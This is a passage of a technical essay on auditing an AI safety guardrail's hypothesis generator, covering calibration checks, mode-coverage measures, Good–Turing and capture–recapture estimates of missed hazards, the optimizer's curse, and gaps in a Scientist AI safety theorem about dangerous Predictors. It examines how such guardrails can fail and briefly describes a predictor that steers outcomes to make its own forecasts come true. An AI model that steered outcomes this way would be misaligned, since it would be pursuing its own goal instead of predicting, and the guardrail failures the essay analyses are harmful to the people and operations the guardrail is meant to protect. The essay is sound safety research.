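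Averaging can hide other errors. A network that ignores the data and always returns the prior passes the ordinary check, and *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (2021) calls this a realistic failure. A guardrail with that fault would assign the same risk to an idle server and to one that runs a warehouse's cooling. Modrák and colleagues show that the check can catch this fault if the test quantity also depends on the data, and they recommend the likelihood. *Posterior SBC* (2025) points out that errors in different regions can cancel over the whole prior, so it checks calibration only among the possibilities that the observed data leave plausible. According to *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (2026), passing a broader check does not make up for failing a narrower one like this.

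All these checks depend on where the simulated cases come from. If the tester simulates servers from the generator's own hypotheses, no simulated server will run a cooling system, and the generator will pass perfectly. The simulator has to include hazards from an independent source.

### Has the sampler found every mode?

The checks above start from simulated truths. Samplers are networks that learn to draw from a distribution. Like a theory generator, they often have only a score for each candidate to learn from. Researchers who train samplers commonly rely on the *effective sample size*, which is computed from the ratio of each sample's score to how often the network produces it. If this ratio is the same for all the samples, the effective sample size is a perfect 1.

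*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) shows that effective sample size can be high even when a sampler misses most of the probability. Xu built a sampler that reproduced one of eight clusters exactly and never sampled the other seven. Its effective sample size was about 0.99, although it missed 87% of the probability. Trained networks that found two of the eight clusters scored between 0.91 and 0.97. Similarly, a generator that never proposes Refrigeration but proposes the other four server hypotheses in the right proportions would score a perfect 1, because the score depends only on the hypotheses it proposes.

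Another method compares the probability that the sampler appears to cover with an independent estimate of the total. Xu proves that this comparison detects clusters the sampler never reaches, but not wrong proportions among those it does reach. The effective sample size detects wrong proportions but not missing clusters. A tester who wants to catch both missing and underweighted hypotheses would need both measures, or a method that compares the weights directly.

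Xu's own method searches for peaks in the score from many starting points, estimates the probability around each one, and compares it with where the sampler's output falls. On two of the three test problems, it estimated the missing probability to within about 0.001, using 2.7% of the computation needed to train the sampler. It relies on the slope and curvature of the score, which hypotheses written in sentences don't have. It also missed most of the roughly 1,500 stable arrangements of a 13-atom cluster, finding fewer than 450 in 6,000 searches.

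When the modes are known in advance, testers can check whether each one is covered. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) uses artificial targets with 40, 80 and 120 modes, and *Beyond ELBOs* (2024) introduces a coverage score from 0 to 1 for targets with known modes. But coverage scores can be too high. *CADMA* (2026) shows that a common one counts real coverage together with examples that the generator has in effect dropped, because a nearby match is enough even where there are too few generated examples to match each one separately. If a generator proposed only one of the 40 cold-room versions of Refrigeration, such a score might count all 40 as covered. The harm estimate would be 0.24%, and the guardrail would accept.

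These measures also ignore harm, so a mode that predicts disaster counts no more than a harmless one of the same size. A tester could correct this by multiplying each known mode's weight by its predicted harm, which gives harm-weighted recall again. A tester cannot do this for unknown modes. Xu proves that no finite number of queries can rule out an undiscovered region that holds most of the probability, because it could lie far from every point the search has tried. If a single search has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of reaching a region, 1,000 searches may well miss it, and Xu's built-in warning for incomplete searches can then fail too.

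## Estimating what is missing when the right answer is unknown

Auditors of a guardrail in use have no complete list of hypotheses to check it against. They can still estimate how much the hypothesis generator misses by measuring how often it repeats itself, how much independent lists of hazards overlap, and how much harm follows the actions the guardrail accepts. Statisticians developed these methods for other purposes, and nobody seems to have used them to audit a guardrail's hypotheses. Each method depends on an assumption, and if that assumption is false, the method can underestimate the missing danger.

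### Hypotheses that appear only once

During the Second World War, the German navy's Enigma operators chose a three-letter sequence from a book as part of each key. Alan Turing wanted to know how likely the next sequence was to be one that the codebreakers had already seen. His colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953, as McAllester and Schapire recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*. It estimates the probability that the next draw will be something new:

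Unseen mass ≈ (number of items that appeared exactly once) ÷ (number of draws)

Suppose an auditor asks the generator 500 times for a hypothesis about the old server, and ten hypotheses come up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next request produces a new hypothesis is 10 ÷ 500, or about 2%. Statisticians usually call this probability the missing mass, but "unseen mass" is less confusing here because it is a share of the generator's output, not of the posterior.

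The method works because each of the 500 draws can be compared with the other 499, as if it had been drawn last. A draw would have been new if its hypothesis appeared only once in the whole sample. The share of such draws is the Good–Turing estimate. On average, the estimate is never too low, and it is too high by at most one divided by the number of draws, or 0.2 percentage points here.

A single estimate can still be far off. McAllester and Schapire prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

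unseen mass ≤ estimate + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ) ÷ draws)

With 500 draws and 95% confidence, the added term is about 41 percentage points, so an estimate of 2% shows only that the unseen mass is below 43%. A tighter bound quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a margin of about 23 points in either direction. Reducing that margin to half a point would take about a million draws.

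These guarantees cover every possible distribution, so they are pessimistic. If five other hypotheses appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation puts the typical error at about 0.9 percentage points, which is much better but still nearly as large as a 1% threshold. When the unseen mass is very small, the estimate can be wrong by a large factor. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no method can keep the error small relative to the unseen mass for every distribution.

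The draws also have to be independent. If the auditor asks for a single list of 500 hypotheses, the generator will probably avoid repeating itself. Nearly every hypothesis will then appear only once, and the estimate of what is missing will be close to 100% regardless of how many hypotheses the generator can produce.

Paraphrases cause a similar problem, because two wordings of the same hypothesis may each appear once. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the Good–Turing estimate to language model output and for this reason treats the results as upper bounds. Merging similar answers fixes the problem, but an auditor who merges too freely could group Refrigeration and Backup under "supports other equipment" and not notice that one of them is missing.

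The auditor can also keep the hypotheses separate and count a draw as new only if nothing similar appears among the others. In *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026), Feldman, Kale and colleagues show that the error of this estimate shrinks as the sample grows, for any rule defining "similar" that the auditor fixes in advance. In *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (2026), Yi studies the chance that a new draw resembles something seen exactly a given number of times, such as once, and proves that overlap between groups of similar items increases the worst-case error by at most a constant factor.

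### Unseen harm

The unseen hypotheses matter only if they predict harm, so an auditor can weight the estimate:

Unseen harm ≈ (total predicted harm of the hypotheses that appeared exactly once) ÷ (number of draws)

*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) uses an early version that counts only the "interesting" items that have appeared exactly once. Feldman and colleagues' framework also allows weights between 0 and 1, which can be probabilities of harm.

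Suppose nine of the ten hypotheses that appeared once predict a 0.2% chance of harm and the other predicts 80%. These predictions sum to 81.8%, and dividing by 500 gives 0.16%. If the generator samples hypotheses in proportion to their posterior weights, the hypotheses it has not yet proposed would add about 0.16 percentage points to the harm estimate. Nearly all of this comes from a single draw. If the tenth hypothesis had also predicted 0.2%, the estimate would have been 0.004%, about 40 times lower.

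This estimate is another reason to define harm before the audit starts. Feldman and colleagues prove that using the same sample to choose a category and to make the estimate for it can make the estimate unreliable. They also show that the loss of reliability is limited if the choice reveals little about the sample. An auditor who picks one of eight definitions written in advance reveals at most three bits about the sample, which has little effect on the estimate when there are thousands of draws.

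Even a perfect Good–Turing estimate covers only hypotheses the generator would eventually propose. If it never proposes Refrigeration, 500 draws should still produce each of the other four server hypotheses repeatedly, with the rarest, Disconnected, appearing about five times. If no hypothesis appears exactly once, the estimated unseen mass is zero, even though the list lacks 4% of the posterior weight and more than 95% of the harm.

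*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI systems that generate ideas, check them and retrain on the ones that pass. The Good–Turing estimate describes the variety in the current batch, not the valid ideas the system has yet to discover. Retraining can make a system fixate on its early successes. In the paper's model, tying each new version to a fixed starting distribution prevents this, but it can't introduce an idea to which the generator gives zero probability. Such an idea has to come from another source, such as human guidance.

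The estimate is therefore most useful for deciding whether to keep sampling. If it is high, the auditor should continue, because the generator can still produce new hypotheses. If it is close to zero, more samples will add little, and the auditor should look for missing hypotheses elsewhere.

### Lists from independent sources

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by tagging one catch and checking how many fish in a second catch have tags. This method, *capture–recapture*, also works with lists of hazards. Suppose the generator lists 30 hazards, the warehouse technicians list 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The generator found 18 of the technicians' 24, or 75%. If it found 75% of all hazards, its 30 imply a total of 40:

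Total ≈ (first list × second list) ÷ overlap = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

The two lists together contain 36 different hazards, which leaves an estimated four that nobody has found.

The calculation assumes that finding a hazard on one list makes it no more or less likely to be on the other. This assumption usually fails because some hazards are easier to think of than others. Suppose there are 60 hazards, and 20 of them are so obscure that neither source could name them. The generator finds 75% of the other 40, the technicians find 60%, and on average 18 appear on both lists. These are the same numbers as before, so the estimate is still four unfound hazards, when there are actually 24.

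The estimate can also be too high. If the generator mostly lists software faults and the technicians mostly list mechanical ones, the overlap might be only six, and the estimated total would be 120. Estimates that are too low are the greater concern for an auditor, because two sources that share training data or a network diagram will tend to miss the same faults.

Software engineers have tested capture–recapture on inspections, in which several people read a document and list its defects. Petersson, Thelin and colleagues (2004) reviewed this research in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. They reported that the method was first used on inspections in 1992 and that most of the research evaluated the models, and they concluded that the field lacked experience of applying them.

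*Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no capture-recapture model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the underestimates were substantial. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the method underestimated the remaining faults, because software work doesn't fully meet its assumptions. They improved the estimates with a correction based on past experience. For a guardrail, an auditor could base the correction on tests in which they already know the missing hazard.

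*A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998) tested these methods on inspections of requirements documents for NASA's satellite ground software. It estimated the number of defects from the results of every possible combination of two to six professional inspectors, then compared each estimate with the number that later turned up. Models that let some defects be harder to find than others suited the data best, but occasionally gave extremely inaccurate estimates.

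An alternative to capture–recapture sorts the defects by how many inspectors found each one, fits a curve to those counts, and extends it to estimate how many defects nobody found. This method also failed at times, as in one inspection where it greatly overestimated the total even though the team had found 13 of 15 defects, each spotted by at least two people. Briand and colleagues avoided extreme errors with a procedure that chose between the two methods. An auditor with a single generator and one group of experts has only two lists, and the evidence for capture–recapture is weakest in that case.

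Counting hazards also ignores how much each one matters, so the auditor can add up weight × harm instead. Suppose the generator's 30 hypotheses add 0.6 percentage points to the harm estimate, the technicians' 24 add 2.0 points, and the 18 that they share add 0.5 points. The generator found 75% of the technicians' hypotheses but only 25% of the harm those hypotheses add. If the lists are independent, the estimated total is 0.6 × 2.0 ÷ 0.5, or 2.4 points. The two lists together account for 2.1 points, so about 0.3 points remain unfound.

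The technicians' list was worth collecting even if the figure of 0.3 is unreliable. With a threshold of 1%, the guardrail accepts the action if it considers only the generator's hypotheses, but rejects it once the technicians' hypotheses are included.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Outcomes can reveal dangers that no source proposed. Suppose the guardrail accepts 400 actions with an average estimated risk of 0.5%, so the expected number of harms is two. If seven occur, the estimates are probably too low, because seven or more would happen only about 0.5% of the time if the estimates were right and the harms were independent.

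The result depends heavily on whether the harms are independent. If one faulty power supply caused five of the seven harms, there were only three separate incidents, and three or more would happen about a third of the time when two are expected. The auditor should therefore group harms by cause before testing the total.

If more harms occur than the guardrail predicted, the excess alone doesn't show why its estimates were too low. But auditors can check the guardrail's log to see whether the generator had proposed the cause of each incident.

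A long record without harm is needed to show that the risk is very low. If the true risk per action is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3 ÷ n. After 300 actions without harm, the auditor can say that the average risk is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 actions without harm. At 2,000 accepted actions a month, that would take 15 months, and the guardrail, the agent and the servers would have to stay much the same throughout.

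The bound also applies only to the mixture of actions in the record. Thousands of harmless log deletions provide little evidence about the first shutdown of a refrigeration server. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the Good–Turing estimate to predict how often a machine-learning system will meet situations for which it has too little data or none. An auditor could apply a similar estimate to the guardrail's log. If 40 of last month's 2,000 actions were each the only one of their kind, about 2% of next month's are likely to be of a new kind, for which the record provides almost no evidence about safety.

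The record can also miss harms. Spoiled medicine may go unnoticed for weeks, and nobody learns whether a rejected action would have caused harm. If the company notices only half of all harms, predictions that match the observed rate are about half as high as they should be.

Near misses give the auditor more data. In a near miss, the warehouse might start to warm up after a shutdown, but a technician restores the cooling in time. The guardrail could estimate the probability of both near misses and harm. Suppose its estimates are half the correct size, and the auditor raises an alarm if the number of events is so high that it would occur less than 5% of the time if the estimates were correct. The auditor would detect the error only about 21% of the time if the guardrail predicted two harms in total, but about 97% of the time if it predicted 20 near misses.

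Good predictions of near misses don't guarantee good predictions of harm. The guardrail may accurately predict how often cooling fails but overestimate how often someone restores it in time. Even so, each near miss has a real cause that the auditor can look for in the log.

### Lower bounds on risk

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) studies how likely a language model is to give a harmful answer to a particular prompt. Repeated sampling often produced no harmful answers, in which case the standard method gives a lower bound of zero and an upper bound that depends on the number of samples.

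Their own method uses the probability that a language model assigns to every possible next word or part of a word. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the words or parts of words in it. The algorithm searches the branching tree of possible answers, favouring branches where the model's internal activity resembles its activity during known harmful answers. It then adds up the probabilities of the harmful branches it finds. Unexplored branches can only increase this total, so it is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer even if the search was poor.

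In one test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was asked about making explosives, and an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names. Under one setting, random sampling found no harmful answers, which gave an upper bound of about 5% on the probability of a harmful answer. With the same number of generated tokens, the search established a lower bound of about four in ten million. The true probability could be anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of about 100,000. The lower bound is also only as reliable as the rule for classifying answers as harmful.

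The same reasoning applies to a guardrail. If the estimator estimates Refrigeration's weight and predicted harm correctly, the full estimate must be at least the 3.2% that this hypothesis alone contributes, whatever other hypotheses are missing. One reinsertion test can therefore prove that an estimate of 0.16% is far too low, although no lower bound can show that an estimate is high enough.

### The optimizer's curse

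Accepted actions can turn out more harmful than predicted even if the estimator has no overall bias. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, each with a correct risk of 1.2%. The guardrail estimates the risk at 0.6% for half of them and 1.8% for the other half, so its average estimate is correct. But with a 1% threshold, it accepts only the 500 actions whose risk it underestimates. The estimates predict three harms from these actions, but on average there will be six.

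Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, a decision-maker chooses among three equally good options using unbiased estimates with independent errors. On average, the option with the best estimate is 0.85 standard deviations worse than its estimate. With 30 equally good options, the gap is about two standard deviations.

The gap shrinks if one option is clearly better, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007) gives new figures after a reader found a simulation error. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time, but the average disappointment is still 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 in the original paper.

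Random omissions produce the same effect. As before, even a perfect sampler has about a 13% chance of missing Refrigeration in 50 draws. If an agent submits 30 versions of the same shutdown request and the guardrail makes 50 new draws for each, the guardrail has about a 98% chance of missing Refrigeration at least once and so accepting a version. The guardrail can prevent this by keeping the hypotheses from earlier versions and applying them to later ones.

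In his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Andrew Gelman stresses that the decisions may be reasonable, and that the mistake is to take the winning estimates at face value. Gelman, like Smith and Winkler, recommends hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats each estimate as a noisy measurement and moves it toward the average for similar cases. In the example with 1,000 actions, which all have the same correct risk, this would raise the 0.6% estimates to 1.2%, and the guardrail would reject those actions. But if the generator misses the same hypothesis for every action, the average is also too low, and the adjustment doesn't help.

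Approximations to a Bayesian average have this problem, though an exact average would not, because it already accounts for everything the data leave uncertain. Good test results may not rule the problem out. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves that an accurate, stable model can still lead to overoptimistic estimates for the decisions it recommends. Its example also shows that re-estimating the model on different parts of the data can reproduce the same optimism, so agreement between two runs is only weak evidence that the estimates are sound.

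The best correction depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes accurately estimating a chosen option's value from choosing the best option. An agent choosing the safest of several plans only needs to rank them correctly, but a guardrail with a fixed threshold needs an accurate estimate of the risk itself. The guardrail therefore has more reason to correct its estimates for the actions it accepts.

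### Reserving probability for unlisted hypotheses

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested including a *catch-all hypothesis*, which says that none of the listed hypotheses is true. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) develops this idea with the example of a food inspector. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of contamination in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five dishes she tests are positive. If she started with equal probabilities for the two hypotheses, she should now consider carelessness more than three million times as probable as care. But even in a careless kitchen, five positive tests had a probability of only about one in 3,000. This makes her think of a third explanation, that her test strips are contaminated. With equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as carelessness.

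A guardrail could use the same warning sign. When every listed hypothesis makes the data very improbable, the generator should look for others. This wouldn't help with the old server, because Refrigeration explains its past behaviour no better than the other hypotheses do.

Wenmackers and Romeijn make room for the catch-all by multiplying the probabilities of the listed hypotheses by 1 − τ, where τ is the probability that none of them is true. A newly proposed hypothesis takes its prior from the catch-all, and the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities stay the same. A later paper, *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021), shows that a reasoner using this scheme may fail to converge on the true hypothesis, and offers a version that restores a form of guaranteed convergence.

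Shimony declined to give the catch-all a definite probability, and so do Wenmackers and Romeijn. They also leave open what it predicts, since "none of the above" has no content of its own. A guardrail has to produce a number, so its designers would need to go further and choose both τ and the harm that the catch-all predicts, h_C:

Estimate with reserve = (1 − τ) × p_R + τ × h_C

Suppose the designers reserve 2% and assume a 50% chance of harm. The reserve then adds 2% × 50%, or one percentage point, to every estimate. With a 1% threshold, the guardrail rejects every action whose listed hypotheses predict any harm. The table shows the highest p_R (the estimate from the listed hypotheses) that would still pass under different assumptions.

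| Reserve (τ) | Catch-all predicts 10% harm | 50% harm | 100% harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.99% | 0.95% | 0.90% |
| 0.5% | 0.95% | 0.75% | 0.50% |
| 2% | 0.82% | 0 | Nothing passes |

A smaller reserve keeps the guardrail usable but may not cover the danger. Refrigeration has 4% of the posterior weight and fits the data no better than the alternatives, so a 2% reserve would have been too small to cover it.

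The reserve can also make the guardrail more lenient, rather than more cautious as intended, if the guardrail compares the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing, as in the 2026 Scientist AI design. If the listed hypotheses put these risks at 0.5% and 0.05%, acting multiplies the odds of harm by about ten. Adding the same reserve of one percentage point to both raises them to about 1.5% and 1.05%, so acting seems to multiply the odds by only 1.4. To avoid this, the designers should count only the additional harm the action could cause if an unlisted hypothesis were true.

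The reserve should therefore vary with the action. Deleting a temporary file on an isolated test machine can do little damage under any hypothesis, so both τ and h_C can be small. Switching off a server with unknown connections calls for a larger reserve, and the estimates from sampling and from independent lists can help set its size. In the earlier example, the harm-weighted Good–Turing estimate was 0.16 percentage points, which would leave most of a 1% threshold free. But that estimate covers only hypotheses the generator would eventually propose, so the reserve should be at least that large.

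When the reserve causes a rejection, the designers could also gather more information. If the guardrail blocks the shutdown only because the server might be connected to something unlisted, a technician can trace the cables. If they lead only to a disused printer, the designers have a reason to reduce the reserve for that server, and the guardrail can then allow the shutdown.

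## How a harm-focused audit fits the Scientist AI safety argument

LawZero's 2026 safety paper addresses the danger that training produces an estimator with hidden goals, whereas an audit for missing hypotheses looks for gaps that may have nothing to do with goals. The two overlap when one missing hypothesis makes many harm estimates too low at once, because the paper's argument relies on such patterns of error being extremely rare. They also overlap when developers act on audit findings, because some responses would give the estimator a preference it should not have.

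### Training without regard to consequences

A forecaster who can influence events can make their own predictions come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose a World Cup match, then plays for Brazil and loses on purpose. *Consequence-invariant* training aims to remove this incentive. The training objective, the updates and the choice between saved versions of the network must not reward a Predictor (the paper's name for the estimator) for what happens after people use its answers.

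The rule also excludes rewards for good outcomes. If the guardrail blocks a server shutdown and the medicines stay cold, training must not reward that success. The Predictor can still learn to predict that medicines will spoil, and a later training run may include a record of what happened in the warehouse.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the rule. They consider every way of shuffling the future that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, and require training to treat a Predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike. In their example, a number moves up or down one step at a time, and the released prediction influences the direction. Swapping up and down is one such shuffle, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that pushes the number up at −5 must push it down equally hard at +5. It therefore cannot steer the number to 10 from every starting point,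 which would require pushing up at both −5 and +5. It could still steer the number to zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

The exact posterior is consequence-invariant, but so is a Predictor that gives the same answer to every question. Consequence invariance therefore doesn't show that a guardrail recognizes hazards.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

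Even if training aims at the exact posterior, it might produce a dangerous Predictor along the way. The paper's main theorem limits the chance of this. In the theorem, "Predictor" covers everything that contributes to an answer, including any averaging over the generator's hypotheses, so if the generator misses a hypothesis, that counts as an error of the Predictor.

A Predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a chosen limit, compared with releasing no predictions. The probabilities in this comparison come from the exact posterior. The definition doesn't refer to goals or intentions, so a Predictor can count as dangerous whatever the cause of its errors.

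The theorem sorts Predictors into narrow bands with similar training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks are random, before training. C_bad is the most that training can multiply the share in any band. At every step of training,

P(training has produced a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

If at most one random Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. The product of the two numbers limits the dangerous share in every band, so it also limits the average over the bands. Showing that the product is small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

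According to the Scientist AI safety argument, R_shell is small because the harms in question require many coordinated wrong answers, which random errors would hardly ever produce, and C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that points toward the dangerous Predictors.

### Asking about harm without knowing its causes

The paper also requires training to cover safety questions (Requirement 5.17). The training objective is a weighted average of the losses on individual questions, and a minimum share of the weight must go to the questions about harm that the guardrail will use.

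This should help in the server example, where the correct estimate is 3.35%. Missing Refrigeration lowers the estimate to 0.16%, which raises the usual logarithmic loss by about 0.10 bits on average. Missing Backup raises the estimate to 4.4%, which raises the loss by about 0.002 bits. On the harm question, the dangerous omission therefore increases the loss about 50 times as much as the harmless one. The reverse KL divergence ranks the two omissions in the opposite order.

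But the 0.10-bit penalty comes from comparing the answer with the exact posterior, which nobody can compute. A working system has to approximate that comparison, probably with the help of the generator's hypotheses. If the generator never proposes Refrigeration, the approximate target may also be 0.16%, which would remove the penalty. Giving the question more weight would then only fit the Predictor more closely to the wrong answer. Records of past shutdowns that spoiled medicines would correct the answer, but for a rare harm there may be no such records.

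The minimum also applies to the safety questions as a group. Suppose they get 20% of the weight, and one in 10,000 of them depends on a hidden cooling connection like the old server's. Missing every such connection would raise the average loss by only about two millionths of a bit. Developers can therefore satisfy the requirement even if the generator has a serious blind spot, so an auditor has to check the hypotheses as well as the questions.

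### What the theorem leaves open

The safety case excludes honest mistakes only if they are uncoordinated, or "one-off" in the words of LawZero's announcement. A generator that overlooks hidden cooling connections in every building makes an honest mistake that is neither one-off nor uncoordinated. If the resulting harm is large enough, the Predictor is dangerous by the paper's definition. R_shell then has to include such Predictors, and an argument that R_shell is small has to account for them.

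A second gap is that Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data contain enough information for even the exact posterior to reflect the relevant hazards. Suppose the company's records hardly hint at a warehouse, and Refrigeration has a posterior weight of 0.01% instead of 4%. The exact estimate is then about 0.16%, so even a perfect Predictor would let the agent switch off the cooling. A reinsertion test would not change that decision. Only new evidence could, for example from tracing the cable.

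The last gap is the *adequacy condition* in Remark 5.28. Even with the exact posterior, many individually acceptable answers might add up to an unacceptable risk, so the theorem's safety case requires the total to stay within the overall limit. If each answer may raise the log-odds of harm by up to 0.1 and the increases add up, thirty answers could raise the log-odds by 3, which multiplies the odds by about 20 and turns a 0.1% risk into about 2%. According to the paper, designers must check or assume the condition for each harmful event and each way of using the system. An audit for omissions cannot establish it, because the risk could add up this way even if the generator missed nothing.

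An appendix gives a fallback argument for readers who doubt that training avoids dangerous Predictors. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the exact posterior, and its guardrail should then be safe if the adequacy condition holds. This result leaves open how much computing power is enough, but an audit can at least show how far the guardrail still falls short on particular hazards.

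### Ten thousand errors with one cause

The paper illustrates how rare dangerous Predictors might be with the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severe harm to many healthy users would probably require a long period of gradual influence, during which the guardrail wrongly accepts one reply after another. With 100 critical replies for each of 100 users, the guardrail would have to make 10,000 errors. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio used a similar argument in his 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. If one move in 100 is good enough at each of 100 turns in a game of Go, random play finds a winning sequence of moves with a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰.

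The tiny number comes from treating the errors as independent, though Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the 1% is only illustrative. One missing hypothesis could make the number much larger. Suppose the chatbot harms users by constantly reassuring them, which slowly draws them away from their friends. A guardrail that doesn't consider this mechanism would not flag any single reply. If one Predictor in 1,000 misses the mechanism, and then has a 99.9% chance of making each error, about one Predictor in 22 million makes all 10,000 errors. But if 9,900 errors are enough to cause the harm, almost every Predictor that misses the mechanism is dangerous, so the share is about one in 1,000. With a C_bad of 1,000, the theorem's bound would be an uninformative 100%.

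These figures are invented, but they show that the number of wrong answers matters much less than the number of independent causes. The paper's more technical argument has the same weakness. It treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for each question. If all directions are equally likely and 10,000 of a million questions are critical, those questions should account for about 1% of the total squared error. By the paper's formula, the chance that they account for 2% or more is at most about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰.

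But neural networks reuse the same internal parts for many questions, so some directions are much more likely than others. The paper acknowledges that the bound can collapse if harmful errors lie along "flat" directions, in which Predictors can vary a lot with little effect on the training loss. A blind spot that adds two millionths of a bit to the training loss is a plausible example.

Training may also make a shared omission more common, which would raise C_bad. Even without a signal about consequences, training can drop hypotheses that are complicated, rarely useful or hard to find, and some of these will predict serious harm. In the paper's terms, this would be an accidental correlation between danger and the ordinary features of training, but it can still be strong.

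### The authors' likely answer

Bengio and colleagues don't discuss this objection directly, but judging by their replies to related ones, they would probably say that a hazard supported by the data has weight in the exact posterior. Missing it would then be an error that training penalizes and that more computing power should reduce. They consider a similar case where the Predictor systematically misunderstands the meaning of statements in a way that favours harm. Such a Predictor would count as dangerous, they write, but would have to be rare, because they expect it to conflict with what the data imply about paraphrases and contradictions, and training penalizes such conflicts too.

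That reply works better for misunderstood hypotheses than for missing ones. A Predictor that never considers refrigeration can give the same 0.16% for every paraphrase of the harm question, so no contradiction appears until someone mentions refrigeration.

The authors would also point to caution under uncertainty. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that neural networks will always make mistakes, but that a Scientist AI could estimate how far to trust its own answers and reject questions it cannot answer reliably. The paper formalizes this as *epistemic caution*. At a level of 1%, a Predictor fails if it gives a probability below 0.5% when the exact posterior probability is above 1%. The server guardrail fails this test because it answers 0.16% instead of 3.35%.

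The paper proves that such failures become rare with enough training, but the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge on the exact posterior for nearly all questions that arise in use. That assumption already rules out most of the problem of missing hypotheses. The result is also an average over questions, so a Predictor that fails on 0.1% of them could fail on every question about a server that runs a cooling system.

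Experiments could show how often errors share a cause. Researchers could train many Predictors in an artificial world where the exact posterior is known, group the Predictors by training loss, and count how many of each Predictor's 10,000 harm estimates are seriously too low. If each estimate has a 1% chance of being seriously too low and the errors are independent, nearly every Predictor will have between 70 and 130 such errors. If a few Predictors have thousands, the errors share causes. The researchers could then add missing hypotheses one at a time and see how many estimates each one corrects.

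The Scientist AI safety argument becomes stronger, though still unproven, if no cluster of errors accounts for much harm. If one reinsertion repairs thousands of estimates in many Predictors, R_shell or C_bad is too large for the theorem to be very reassuring.

### What a neutral estimator can judge

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the estimator must be neutral, and they support this with a comparison to proof systems. The comparison depends on what happens when the generator proposes nothing. A verifier that receives no proof rejects the claim. For a guardrail to be as safe, the claim it checks would have to be "this action is safe", so that it would refuse the action when it received no argument. But a guardrail that uses an averaged harm estimate accepts an action if the generator has proposed no reason to expect harm.

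Even a perfectly neutral estimator could therefore put the old server's risk at 0.16%. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio writes that willingness to admit any explanation the data do not contradict is central to the scientific method. A Scientist AI can meet that standard only if its generator proposes those explanations, even if its estimator is neutral.

As a partial check, the estimator can answer the harm question directly, without any hypotheses, and the guardrail can compare this answer with the average. If the direct estimate is 3% and the average is 0.16%, the network may have learned about a danger that isn't on the list, and the generator should search again. The direct estimate could also be wrong, since the paper describes such answers as fast but potentially incoherent. Until someone explains the gap, the cautious choice is to use the higher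 figure.

The guardrail can also use the estimator to find the probability that none of the listed hypotheses is true. The four hypotheses other than Refrigeration have a combined weight of 96%, so if only those four are listed, a good estimator should return 4%. The estimator can then estimate the probability of harm if none of the four is true. Both probabilities come from the estimator, so the designers wouldn't have to choose a reserve by hand.

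Agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence, because the generator also influences what the estimator learns. The comparison is worth making because it requires few resources, but it can't replace hypotheses from an independent source.

### Does weighting harm create a preference?

Fornasiere and colleagues write that a classifier has no goal if it only learns to assign accurate probabilities, but one that "artificially places double the weight on one class does have a preference". This could rule out a harm-weighted audit, or even the requirement to cover safety questions, depending on whether the weight applies to a question or to one of its answers.

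Suppose the correct probability of harm is p, and training doubles the loss for cases in which harm occurs. The answer with the lowest expected loss is no longer p but

2p / (1 + p)

For the old server, this raises the estimate from 3.35% to about 6.5%. The estimator now overestimates the probability of harm, which is the kind of preference Fornasiere and colleagues describe. The designers could instead get the same decisions by lowering the threshold from 1% to about 0.5%, and the estimator would still report the correct probability.

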